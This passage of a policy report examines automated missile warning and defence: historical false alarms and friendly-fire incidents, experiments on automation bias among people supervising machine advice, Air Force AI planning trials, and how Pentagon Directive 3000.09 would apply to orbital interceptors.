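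The next false alarms came from a routine check of NORAD's lines to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. Hart and Goldwater (1980) told the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that a faulty 46-cent chip had begun to replace some of the zeros with twos at random.

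Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the longest of these alarms, on 3 June 1980, from declassified documents:

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC sends bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
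| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
| 14 | The Pentagon's duty officer calls a conference of the command posts |
| 15 | NORAD assesses the data as false |
| 24 | The duty officer raises the conference to a higher level of threat |
| 26 | The Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 32 | The conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

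The crews had good reason to doubt the warning. According to Hart and Goldwater, the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different command posts saw different numbers. Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote to President Carter in the Department of Defense memo *False Missile Alert* (1980) that duty officers suspected a false alarm from the beginning because the same display boards showed both the sensor readings and the computer's output.

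The alarm lasted 33 minutes and escalated even after NORAD had called the data false. Hart and Goldwater say the higher-level conference was meant to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this too generous and thinks that staff were by then simply following checklists. The events of 6 June support his view. NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and a software trap installed after the first alarm failed to stop the false data. SAC again sent crews to start their engines, and kept them on alert for 13 minutes after the command posts had ended their conference.

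Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not come close to launching a nuclear war, but GAO told Congress in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators' view is better supported for June 1980, because every step SAC took was reversible and a launch would have required many more decisions. But they considered only the American side. Soviet officers who saw bombers preparing to leave might have raised their own alert. When journalists asked about such a chain reaction, an American official could not rule it out.

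The date of the best-known story from these alarms is uncertain. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, to report 2,200 incoming missiles. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The figure of 2,200 contains only twos and zeros, which fits the faulty chip and therefore 1980, but the memoir that tells the story attributes the alarm to exercise tapes, which fits 1979.

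These alarms were exceptions among many routine ones. Between January 1979 and June 1980, the command posts held 3,850 conferences, about seven a day, to discuss possible launches, other heat sources and changes to the sensors. Of these, 147 concerned possible threats to North America. Four led to the higher-level conference, and none was an attack. These figures are a real example of the earlier calculation about rare launches and false alerts.

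### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 is the closest precedent for an onboard detector's mistakes, because the false signal came from the scene the satellites were observing. The Soviet Union had just brought its Oko satellites into service to extend its warning of an American attack from about 15 minutes to perhaps 30. That night the warning centre's computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more.

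*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite, about 32,000 km up, viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle to reduce reflected sunlight. Near the autumn equinox, however, the satellite, the missile fields and the sun lined up. High clouds over Montana could then reflect sunlight towards the satellite, and the computer counted each successive reflection as another launch. Because the five detections shared one cause, they were much weaker evidence than five independent detections would have been.

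The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes that the crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the visual picture from the satellite did not confirm a launch. Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely, did not believe the United States would start a war with so few missiles, and knew that the system was new and gave false alarms. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, ground radar showed nothing unusual either, though it could not have detected real missiles until some minutes later.

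Some of these reasons would not help an American crew today. A five-missile attack on the Soviet Union by the United States made no sense, but a five-missile attack on the United States by North Korea would be plausible. Petrov also distrusted the system partly because of its poor record, so he would have had less reason to doubt a more reliable one.

Podvig thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the danger. The alarm had already gone up the chain automatically, and nothing suggests that the higher command posts were ready to accept it as real. They could at most have issued a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The safeguard against faulty software was largely this policy of waiting, which is not possible for a boost-phase interceptor because it must respond quickly.

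The following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned a geostationary satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle, which Forden and colleagues see as consistent with their explanation. A Soviet inquiry reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting.

Podvig also records two Soviet incidents in which, as in NORAD's 1979 mistake, practice data entered a live warning system. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode to impress a visiting party official. The simulated Chinese attack reached every higher command post, and an officer cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979, a computer treated a trajectory used for calibration as a real missile.

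### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

Operators can question a false alarm, but when a system misses a real missile they have no alert to question. On 25 February 1991, the Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed in this way when it did not track an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the battery's computer kept time by counting tenths of a second. To use the count in a calculation, it had to convert it into seconds, but one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer's 24-bit registers cut the number short, which lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tenth. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the error had grown to:

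3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 s ≈ 0.34 s

Having seen a Scud once, the radar predicted where it would appear next and examined only a small region there, called the range gate. A wrong time put this region in the wrong place:

| Hours running | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.03 s | 55 m |
| 20 | 0.07 s | 137 m |
| 48 | 0.16 s | 330 m |
| 100 | 0.34 s | 687 m |

The target fell outside the gate once the error exceeded about 137 m. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and its error was five times that distance.

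A prediction depends on the interval between two times, so the errors would have cancelled if the program had made the same error in every time it used. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in 1992 that they did not cancel because programmers had added a more accurate conversion to some parts of the software but not to others.

The Army learned of the problem on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, from Israeli recordings that showed a 20% shift in the gate after eight hours of operation. American commanders had declined to use data recorders because they feared the recorders would shut the system down. Engineers released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February the Patriot office warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify a number of hours. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock, but even a daily restart would have been too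 infrequent, since the shift reaches about 165 m after 24 hours. The corrected software arrived at Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Patriot's designers expected it to run for a few hours at a time against aircraft flying at up to Mach 2, but the Army kept it running for days against missiles flying at about Mach 5. Tracking satellites run continuously for years, and their targets are even faster. A 0.34-second difference between two satellites' clocks would misplace a missile moving at 6 km a second by about 2 km.

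### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But members of the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, told the captain that it was descending towards the ship, and one reported a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after learning of a possible threat.

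The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, put much of the blame on stress and on a crew that interpreted data to fit the attack it expected. The display made this mistake easier because the large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small panel and compare successive numbers to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. Some later analysts also point to a sensor fusion problem. Two ships had given the airliner different track numbers, and the system kept one and reassigned the other to a distant American aircraft that was descending. Anyone who looked up the old number would have seen accurate data for that aircraft instead of the airliner.

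During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified friendly aircraft, and people accepted the classifications. Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported that the batteries shot down a British and an American fighter, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system had classified friendly aircraft as attacking missiles. In a third incident, an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

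The panel also judged Patriot's missile defence in that war a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight interceptions, and the ninth was probable. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. Even so, this record is far better than any available for interceptors in orbit.

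The same settings produced both outcomes. Patriot operated largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust the software. This suits a heavy missile attack, but only nine missiles arrived, among some 41,000 friendly flights, or more than 4,000 flights per missile. The panel estimated that about 60 batteries could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If there were two million, the two shootings amount to one error per million observations, which would be an excellent result in a laboratory test, but two of the 11 targets in these counts were friendly.

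Better data might have prevented the mistakes. The electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves performed very badly, as it had in exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Links to other radars were so poor that a battery could be "very much alone". The panel recommended fixing both and giving operators more control over major actions.

### Recent attacks

Automated systems got far more use in the missile exchanges of 2024 and 2025. US satellites warned of both of Iran's attacks on Israel in 2024, but the results differed. In April Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles, and Israel said that it and its partners had stopped 99% of them. In October Iran launched nearly 200 ballistic missiles, and analysts who counted craters in satellite images estimated that about 30 hit Nevatim air base. The warnings gave people time to shelter both times, but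 they could not make up for missiles that were hard to intercept or a shortage of interceptors. Israel may also have let some missiles fall where it expected little damage.

Holding fire can be sensible. When Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, President Trump said that the defenders had shot down 13 and let one go because it was heading somewhere harmless. The Pentagon later acknowledged that a missile had hit the base, and satellite images showed that a dome housing communications equipment was gone. It is not clear from public information whether this was the missile the defenders let go. General Dan Caine, the most senior US military officer, said the Patriot crews had about two minutes to succeed or fail.

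In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, a commentary on Golden Dome, treat this as a failure to tell friend from enemy. Press reports also quoted officials who believed the drone had flown too low for the base to detect, in which case the failure was in detection. In December 2023, drones flew over Langley air base in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them, but according to Gopalaswamy and Dant, no one had the authority to act.

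They also argue that warships in the Red Sea "lost the exchange" by firing interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as the Houthi drones they destroyed. This comparison leaves out the value of the ships. A $2 million interceptor is worth firing at any drone with a 1% chance of causing more than $200 million of damage. The more serious problem is that a ship can run out of interceptors.

In December 2024 the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a cruise missile. Both aviators ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation criticised the decision to fire and found problems with the ship's identification equipment and its coordination with the aircraft carrier. Similar friendly fire had occurred in 2003 with a different defence system.

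Full automation works well for Israel's public alarms. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that a radar detection can trigger a warning within seconds without human involvement, under rules that the authorities wrote in advance and have practised against thousands of real launches. An error rate that is acceptable for these alarms may be unacceptable for interception, because a false alarm sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception can kill an aircrew.

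### Causes, and what onboard processing would change

Most of these incidents had several causes. The next table gives the main one and the likely effect of moving detection and tracking onto satellites:

| Incident | Main cause | Effect of onboard processing |
|---|---|---|
| NORAD, 1979; Soviet radar site, 1978 | Bad input: practice data | Worse if satellites run tests while on duty |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip and poor message design | Little, but the sensor data that exposed the fault may be missing |
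| Soviet satellite, 1983 | Wrong classification | Better with several views, worse without images |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Crew misread correct data | None |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Software error | Worse if every satellite runs the same program |
| Patriot, 2003 | Wrong classification and misplaced trust | Better if satellite tracks reach the battery |
| Langley, 2023 | Unclear authority | None |
| Tower 22, 2024 | Disputed | Little, since small drones give off little heat |

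The main risk of onboard processing is that operators lose the evidence they need to check a warning. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, people rejected the computer's conclusion after comparing it with evidence closer to the sensor. Operators cannot make that comparison if a satellite sends only tracks. Raw data sent later, when the links have room, helps engineers but arrives too late for an officer who has two minutes to decide. A better arrangement would be to attach a few small images to each new track. Ten images of 64 × 64 pixels, at two bytes a pixel, total about 82 kilobytes, which a 100-megabit-per-second link can send in less than a hundredth of a second.

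Stored test images can expose a jammed detector, but they also put simulated missiles into a live system. The software would have to mark every such detection so that no later program could mistake it for a real one. NORAD's changes after 1980 apply here too. It stopped using the attack format for routine messages, added software to check that outgoing messages matched their source, and gave its own crew a display they had lacked, showing what the other command posts were receiving. SAC instructed its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with data from the sensors before alerting the bombers.

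One advantage of onboard processing is that engineers can correct software errors by radio instead of flying the correction to a war zone, but they have to notice the error first. The warning about the error at Dhahran came from an ally's recordings, which is another reason for satellites to keep sending some raw data to the ground.

Several of these systems failed in conditions their designers had not planned for. One Patriot had been running for days, another was operating among thousands of friendly aircraft, and a satellite was in its first autumn of service. Learned models are also prone to failure on images unlike those they were trained on, so newer software does not obviously solve the problem.

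### What the record leaves out

There are too few cases to estimate how often such failures occur, and governments choose which ones to disclose. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot findings but classified the full report. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data caused by its own equipment, though its staff guessed that this happened two or three times a year. Soviet evidence comes mostly from memoirs and interviews. Several years after the American repairs, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* found that false events had not stopped.

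The warning cases also make human judgement look better than it may be. No one has launched a nuclear attack on the United States or the Soviet Union, so an officer who dismissed every alarm would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews who recognised the false data could also have recognised a real attack that began with false data. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one. In conventional wars, where real attacks have occurred, both hesitation and haste have killed people.

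None of the inquiries into these warning failures, or into Patriot's, concerned a learned model. Investigators traced the Dhahran failure to a single conversion in the program and blamed the 1980 alarms on one chip. The chip does not fully explain those alarms, because random twos cannot account for the 9,000 missiles that appeared on one screen on 28 May. If a neural network mistook a cloud for a missile, there might be no faulty line of code or component to find. Its output would also be harder to check during an alarm. In 1980 SAC could telephone NORAD and ask what the sensors had seen. Podvig points out that such a call may not help if the people answering it do not know how the software reached its result.

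## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

A common safeguard in automated missile defence is a person who must approve a shot or can stop one. NORAD's crews recognised false warnings in 1979 and 1980, but Patriot crews in 2003 accepted the computer's errors and shot down friendly aircraft. Such incidents are too rare to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Experiments can measure this, but so far they have used tasks very different from assessing a launch seen from orbit.

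### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms, acting on wrong advice and failing to act because the machine raised no alert. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the Vincennes, who fired on an airliner although their computer had correct data on it.

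A veto helps only if the person rejects false alerts much more often than real ones. Its net benefit is:

benefit = cFH − wTM

Here F and T are the numbers of false and real alerts, c and w are the shares of each that the person rejects, H is the harm from acting on a false alert, and M is the harm from ignoring a real one. With 1,000 alerts of each kind, an officer who rejects 80% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones prevents 800 mistakes and causes 50. If ignoring a real missile is more than 16 times as harmful as acting on a false alert, even this skilled officer makes the outcome worse than if every alert were acted on.

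With only 10 real alerts for every 1,000 false ones, the break-even ratio rises from 16 to 1,600. The same officer is therefore much more useful in peacetime than during a large attack. The harm from a false alert also varies, since wasting an interceptor does far less harm than destroying an airliner. An experiment has to measure both c and w to show whether a veto protects anyone.

### Identifying aircraft with advice

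*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used features such as tail shape to decide whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten test rounds, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and some features hidden.

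In most rounds, participants then received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, they changed it 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds and 1.7 points more often when the AI was supposedly well tested. Confidence in their own ability made them change it less often. People who got every practice aircraft right changed their answer 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

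Horowitz and Kahn measured experience with AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and practical use into one index. The predicted chance of changing an answer on AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for those with some background, and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers attribute this pattern to people with a little knowledge overestimating how well they understand AI, while people with more knowledge recognise its limits.

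These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. Participants identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by following advice. The random assignment shows that the description of the adviser changed behaviour, but it cannot establish an effect of experience with AI, which participants already had or lacked before the study. The study also provides little evidence about time pressure alone, because the harder rounds hid more of the aircraft and always came last.

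### West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a fair stand-in for the junior personnel who would do such work. Kahn and colleagues tested this by giving the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They estimated with a model that, in the easier rounds, cadets had an 8.3% chance of switching to wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

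Military or AI training may explain the difference, but the study cannot establish this. The cadets were much better at the task, getting 77% correct in the practice rounds compared with 52% for the civilians. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. Also, the civilians took part in 2022, before chatbots were common. The result for cadets is based on only 20 cases in which they followed wrong advice.

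The study's figures for algorithm aversion are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and say they counted only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer. However, the 236 cadets each had five easier rounds and received AI advice in four rounds out of nine, which would produce about 520 easier rounds with AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the cadet. The analysis counts 516 trials, so it seems to include those in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and to treat keeping the same answer as rejection.

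If the cadets' first answers were right as often as they were during practice, then in about 200 of the 229 cases counted as rejecting the advice, the cadets actually agreed with it. On the same assumption, cadets gave up a right answer because of wrong advice about 10% of the time, and civilians did so about a third of the time. The gap in automation bias between the two groups would then be wider than published, and most of the evidence that people reject good advice too often would disappear.

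Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as well tested (8.5% against 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues see this as sensible trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. But the "well-tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment, so the result also shows that an unsupported claim about testing can influence trained users.

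Two features of the experiment probably make automation bias look milder than it would be in missile warning. Participants formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, whereas a warning officer usually learns of a launch from the machine. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. As warning software improves, its remaining errors could therefore become harder for people to catch.

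The experiment did not test whether people notice a target that the machine has missed, which is the kind of failure that occurred with the Patriot battery at Dhahran. A satellite that sends down only tracks would give an officer little chance of noticing a missed target.

### Patriot crews

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on air and missile defence for more than 35 years. In 2004 the head of the Army's air defence branch, Major General Michael Vane, asked the laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the laboratory's team spent that summer and autumn reading documents on the shootings, interviewing people and observing Patriot crews.

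In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces part of the problem to the system's design. Patriot's semi-automatic mode fires only when an operator authorises it, while its automatic mode fires unless an operator intervenes. The logic for the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misclassification is more likely. Its automatic mode nevertheless gave operators few chances to influence its decisions.

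Hawley also blames training. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trusted Patriot more and reduced its crews' training and experience. Instructors emphasised fixed drills, which prepared crews for routine events but not ambiguous ones. Hawley argues that automation often requires more training, because operators have to understand how the system reaches its conclusions to know when to overrule it. He writes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even with someone at the console.

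Hawley's account is expert testimony, so it cannot separate the effects of design, training and fatigue. But he described the risks in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the shootings, which makes his explanation more credible than one devised afterwards. He says specialists can predict the kinds of error well but not their timing or number. He also supports a high level of automation against large missile attacks, when a crew that intervened too often could be overwhelmed.

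In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (2017), Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings had twenty soldiers work through simulated air battles on laptops and compared the soldiers' decisions with a consensus of Patriot experts. The average score was 76% on beginner problems, 64% on intermediate ones and between 42% and 53% on three advanced scenarios. Eleven of the soldiers had been in their current assignment for six months or less.

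Half of the soldiers said their earlier training had always required them to prioritize targets. Only six said it had always required them to deal with misclassified tracks, and three said it never had. This gap is worrying because misclassification was central to the shootings of 2003.

The scores show that difficult air battles challenged these soldiers, but not how they would have performed in combat. None was the kind of commissioned officer who normally makes the firing decision. The exercise put each problem's data on one page and rewarded good decisions over fast ones, so it left out much of the difficulty of a real engagement. The study also provides little evidence that the trainer works, because soldiers rated their own improvement and there was no comparison group.

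### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force's DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) have tested teams in which software proposes plans and people choose among them. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* describes the first as a two-week event with American and Canadian operators. The Air Force said AI made planning seven times faster in that experiment without adding mistakes.

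Seven teams, six from industry and one from the military, took part in each of the second and third experiments. In the second, the teams had to match weapons to targets. In the third, they had to produce fuller plans for problems such as an airstrike or a disabled ship.

| Experiment | Software | People without it | Workable plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | Software "on par" with people; 70% for one tool |
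| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plans in under a minute | About 19 minutes | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |

Accounts of DASH 2 seem to conflict. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) says the software was as accurate as people. But Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Both statements could be true if many of the human plans were also unworkable, as many were in DASH 3. Claude described the software's errors as subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Developers had only two weeks to build the tools.

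*Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley's official account of DASH 3, reports the 97% figure. This result does not show that the tools had overcome the problem Claude described, because the simulation did not fully include weather and staff had to announce effects such as airfield closures manually. The figure also compares the best tool with people's typical performance.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave further caveats in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training, with about 20 pages of unfamiliar material to read beforehand. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all that material so its software could use it. The Air force judged the plans itself, and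 the published accounts do not say the judges were unaware of which plans came from software. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

DASH 3 is still reasonable evidence that software can produce good plans quickly from clean data, but it does not show that people can identify the bad ones. In DASH 2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of those 300 would be flawed. Checking all 300 at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, so in practice a commander would see only a few, and the software's ranking would largely determine the choice.

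In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools so that one identified objects, another matched weapons to them and a third produced plans. An officer said crews completed five or six tasks in the time one had previously taken, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026). Linking tools makes checking more important because any error in one tool carries into the next.

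In a later DASH experiment, a member of the Space Force led the crew. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, reports that workload data supported the view that air and space operators face similar decision problems. But planning an operation over several minutes is a poor proxy for deciding within seconds whether a rocket is hostile.

Commanders are already using related software in war. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that in the 2026 war against Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System delivered targeting information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Before that, an Army unit using Maven had needed only 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. A smaller staff saves labour but leaves fewer people who might notice a mistake.

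### When a veto is real

An improvised veto contributed to one of the 2003 Patriot shootings. After an earlier shooting, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that they could take a second look at each target, but they left the system in automatic mode. When the computer falsely detected a missile, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The first available launcher fired automatically, and its missile hit an American F-18. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know or did not remember that the order would cause a launcher to fire.

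The first veto failed because its effect was unclear. The Air Force then prohibited Patriot crews from firing without specific permission. According to Hawley, getting permission often takes too long against ballistic missiles, so this second veto effectively took Patriot out of the fight.

Having enough time does not guarantee a good decision either, because people who cannot do the task unaided are poor at checking a machine that can. Even the cadets misidentified nearly one in four practice aircraft, although they had clear pictures and no time limit.

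Crews may rarely veto a machine's recommendations because the machine is excellent or because they have stopped checking it, so a low veto rate is weak evidence of either. Researchers can distinguish these cases by giving crews realistic recommendations, some of them wrong, with only as much time to decide as they would have in combat, and counting how many right and wrong ones they reject. A test for boost-phase defence would have to limit the decision to 30 seconds or less and use the same data that the satellites would send.

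### What operators need to see

In AFA's *AI Autonomy in the Fight* (2026), Shannon Pallone, who oversees command systems for the Space Force, described removing automation from a system because its users could not understand its answers. She said they accepted the automation again once they had enough experience to explain to their superiors which factors had produced a recommendation. This shows that explanations can make people willing to use automation, but not that they help people spot its errors.

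Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The most effective designs encourage users to check the answer for themselves. For a missile track, the image itself and a note on whether a second satellite detected the object would be more useful than a sentence such as "plume matches known ICBM." The screen should also show what the system will do if the operator does nothing. That information might have prevented the F-18 shooting.

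Users' preferences don't reliably show what they need. Colonel Tim Helfrich told the same AFA panel that pilots who supervised autonomous aircraft first asked for a lot of information, then wanted much less as they came to trust the system. A simpler screen is easier to use under pressure, but it may omit details that would reveal a rare error.

Confidence scores are also safe to display only if the developers keep them calibrated. The cadets responded to a general description of the adviser rather than a score for each answer, so their results do not show how officers would treat a track marked "90% confident". But the results do suggest that people will act on what they are told about a system even when that information is wrong.

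### Deliberate errors in training

Crews that watch a reliable system may not see it fail for years. Hawley recommends training them on difficult cases so that they learn when to trust the system and when to look more closely. After 2003 the Army added incidents like the shootings to its courses and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But he reports that the Army did not lengthen training substantially, and that similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script.

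Lyell and Coiera's finding on consistently accurate automation is another reason to include deliberate errors in drills, but neither their review nor Hawley's experience shows how many to include. If half the alerts in a drill are false, crews may learn to reject alerts too readily. Instructors can check for this by scoring both the real alerts that crews reject and the false ones they accept. They can also vary the proportion of false alerts so that crews cannot learn it. These drills should run on a separate training system because practice data has entered live warning systems before.

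## Rules and plans for who authorises an engagement

A well-trained officer can prevent a mistaken shot only if the rules leave the officer a decision to make. The United States has a general directive on autonomous weapons and has outlined how people will control Golden Dome, but it has not said who will hold engagement authority over interceptors in orbit.

### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not define "appropriate". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiment, ran the responsible Pentagon office when the current version came out. According to Breaking Defense, he said that the directive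 set requirements and did not prohibit any particular weapon.

The directive classifies weapons by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected, although software may find them, rank them and time the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets by itself. If a person can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", the directive calls it operator-supervised.

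A particular formation of aircraft counts as a specific group, but a type of aircraft does not. By the same logic, an officer who approves a plan to shoot at 12 missiles already on the screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon. If the officer instead orders the system to shoot at any ICBM launched from a certain region, the weapon is autonomous even though a person gave the order, because that person chose only a type of target.

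Autonomous weapons normally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends, that its design accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and that lawyers have reviewed it. Before use, they also check that testing covered realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures.

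Two requirements directly affect learned models. Relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology, and engineers must show that they can reprogram it quickly. But a weapon with substantially different algorithms or targets may need a new approval. If a detector aboard a satellite were part of the weapon, someone would have to decide after each upload whether the change was substantial.

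The deputy secretary of defence can waive the whole review in cases of urgent military need. The review criteria are public, but outsiders cannot tell how often the review is waived or whether any weapon has failed it, because officials declined to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through it. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make the reviews transparent and limit the waivers.

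### Whether the directive fits a weapon in orbit

Some defensive weapons do not need the senior review. The main exemption covers operator-supervised systems for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks that leave little time or involve many weapons at once. It suits a Patriot battery at an air base or the Aegis system on a ship. An orbital interceptor meets only some of its conditions:

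| Condition | Orbital interceptor used against an ICBM |
|---|---|
| The target is equipment, not people | Met, unless the rocket turns out to carry a crew |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Met |
| The weapon may be far from a base it defends if a network links them | Met |
| The weapon provides local defence of a staffed base, or of a vehicle or ship with people aboard | Doubtful, because it defends a continent by striking near the launch site |
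| An operator can stop the engagement in time | Met only if the link works and the interceptor accepts an order to abort |

On the natural reading, such a weapon needs the full review. The Pentagon could argue that it defends particular bases in the United States, but that would be a very broad reading of "local". Programme officials must document any decision to use the exemption but don't have to publish it.

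Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. An interceptor that protected American satellites might qualify, and could then reach orbit without senior review. Using the same interceptor against ICBMs would still require approval, because commanders may not move an exempt weapon to a different role on their own.

For most programmes, formal development starts after the preliminary design review. The companies building orbital interceptors passed a first milestone covering design work and component tests in August 2026, so the first senior review may be close. The second would have to take place before any operational use in 2028, even if the interceptors were called prototypes, because the directive counts prototypes in operational use as fielded weapons.

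The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it may not cover a tracking satellite, even if the satellite's software decides which hot spots count as missiles. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should explicitly include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. Reviewers could already examine such software under the present text, because the Pentagon's dictionary counts the related equipment a weapon needs as part of the weapon system. An explicit rule would still help by stopping a programme from dividing the kill chain into parts and treating the part that selects the target as mere data processing.

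### Changes in 2026

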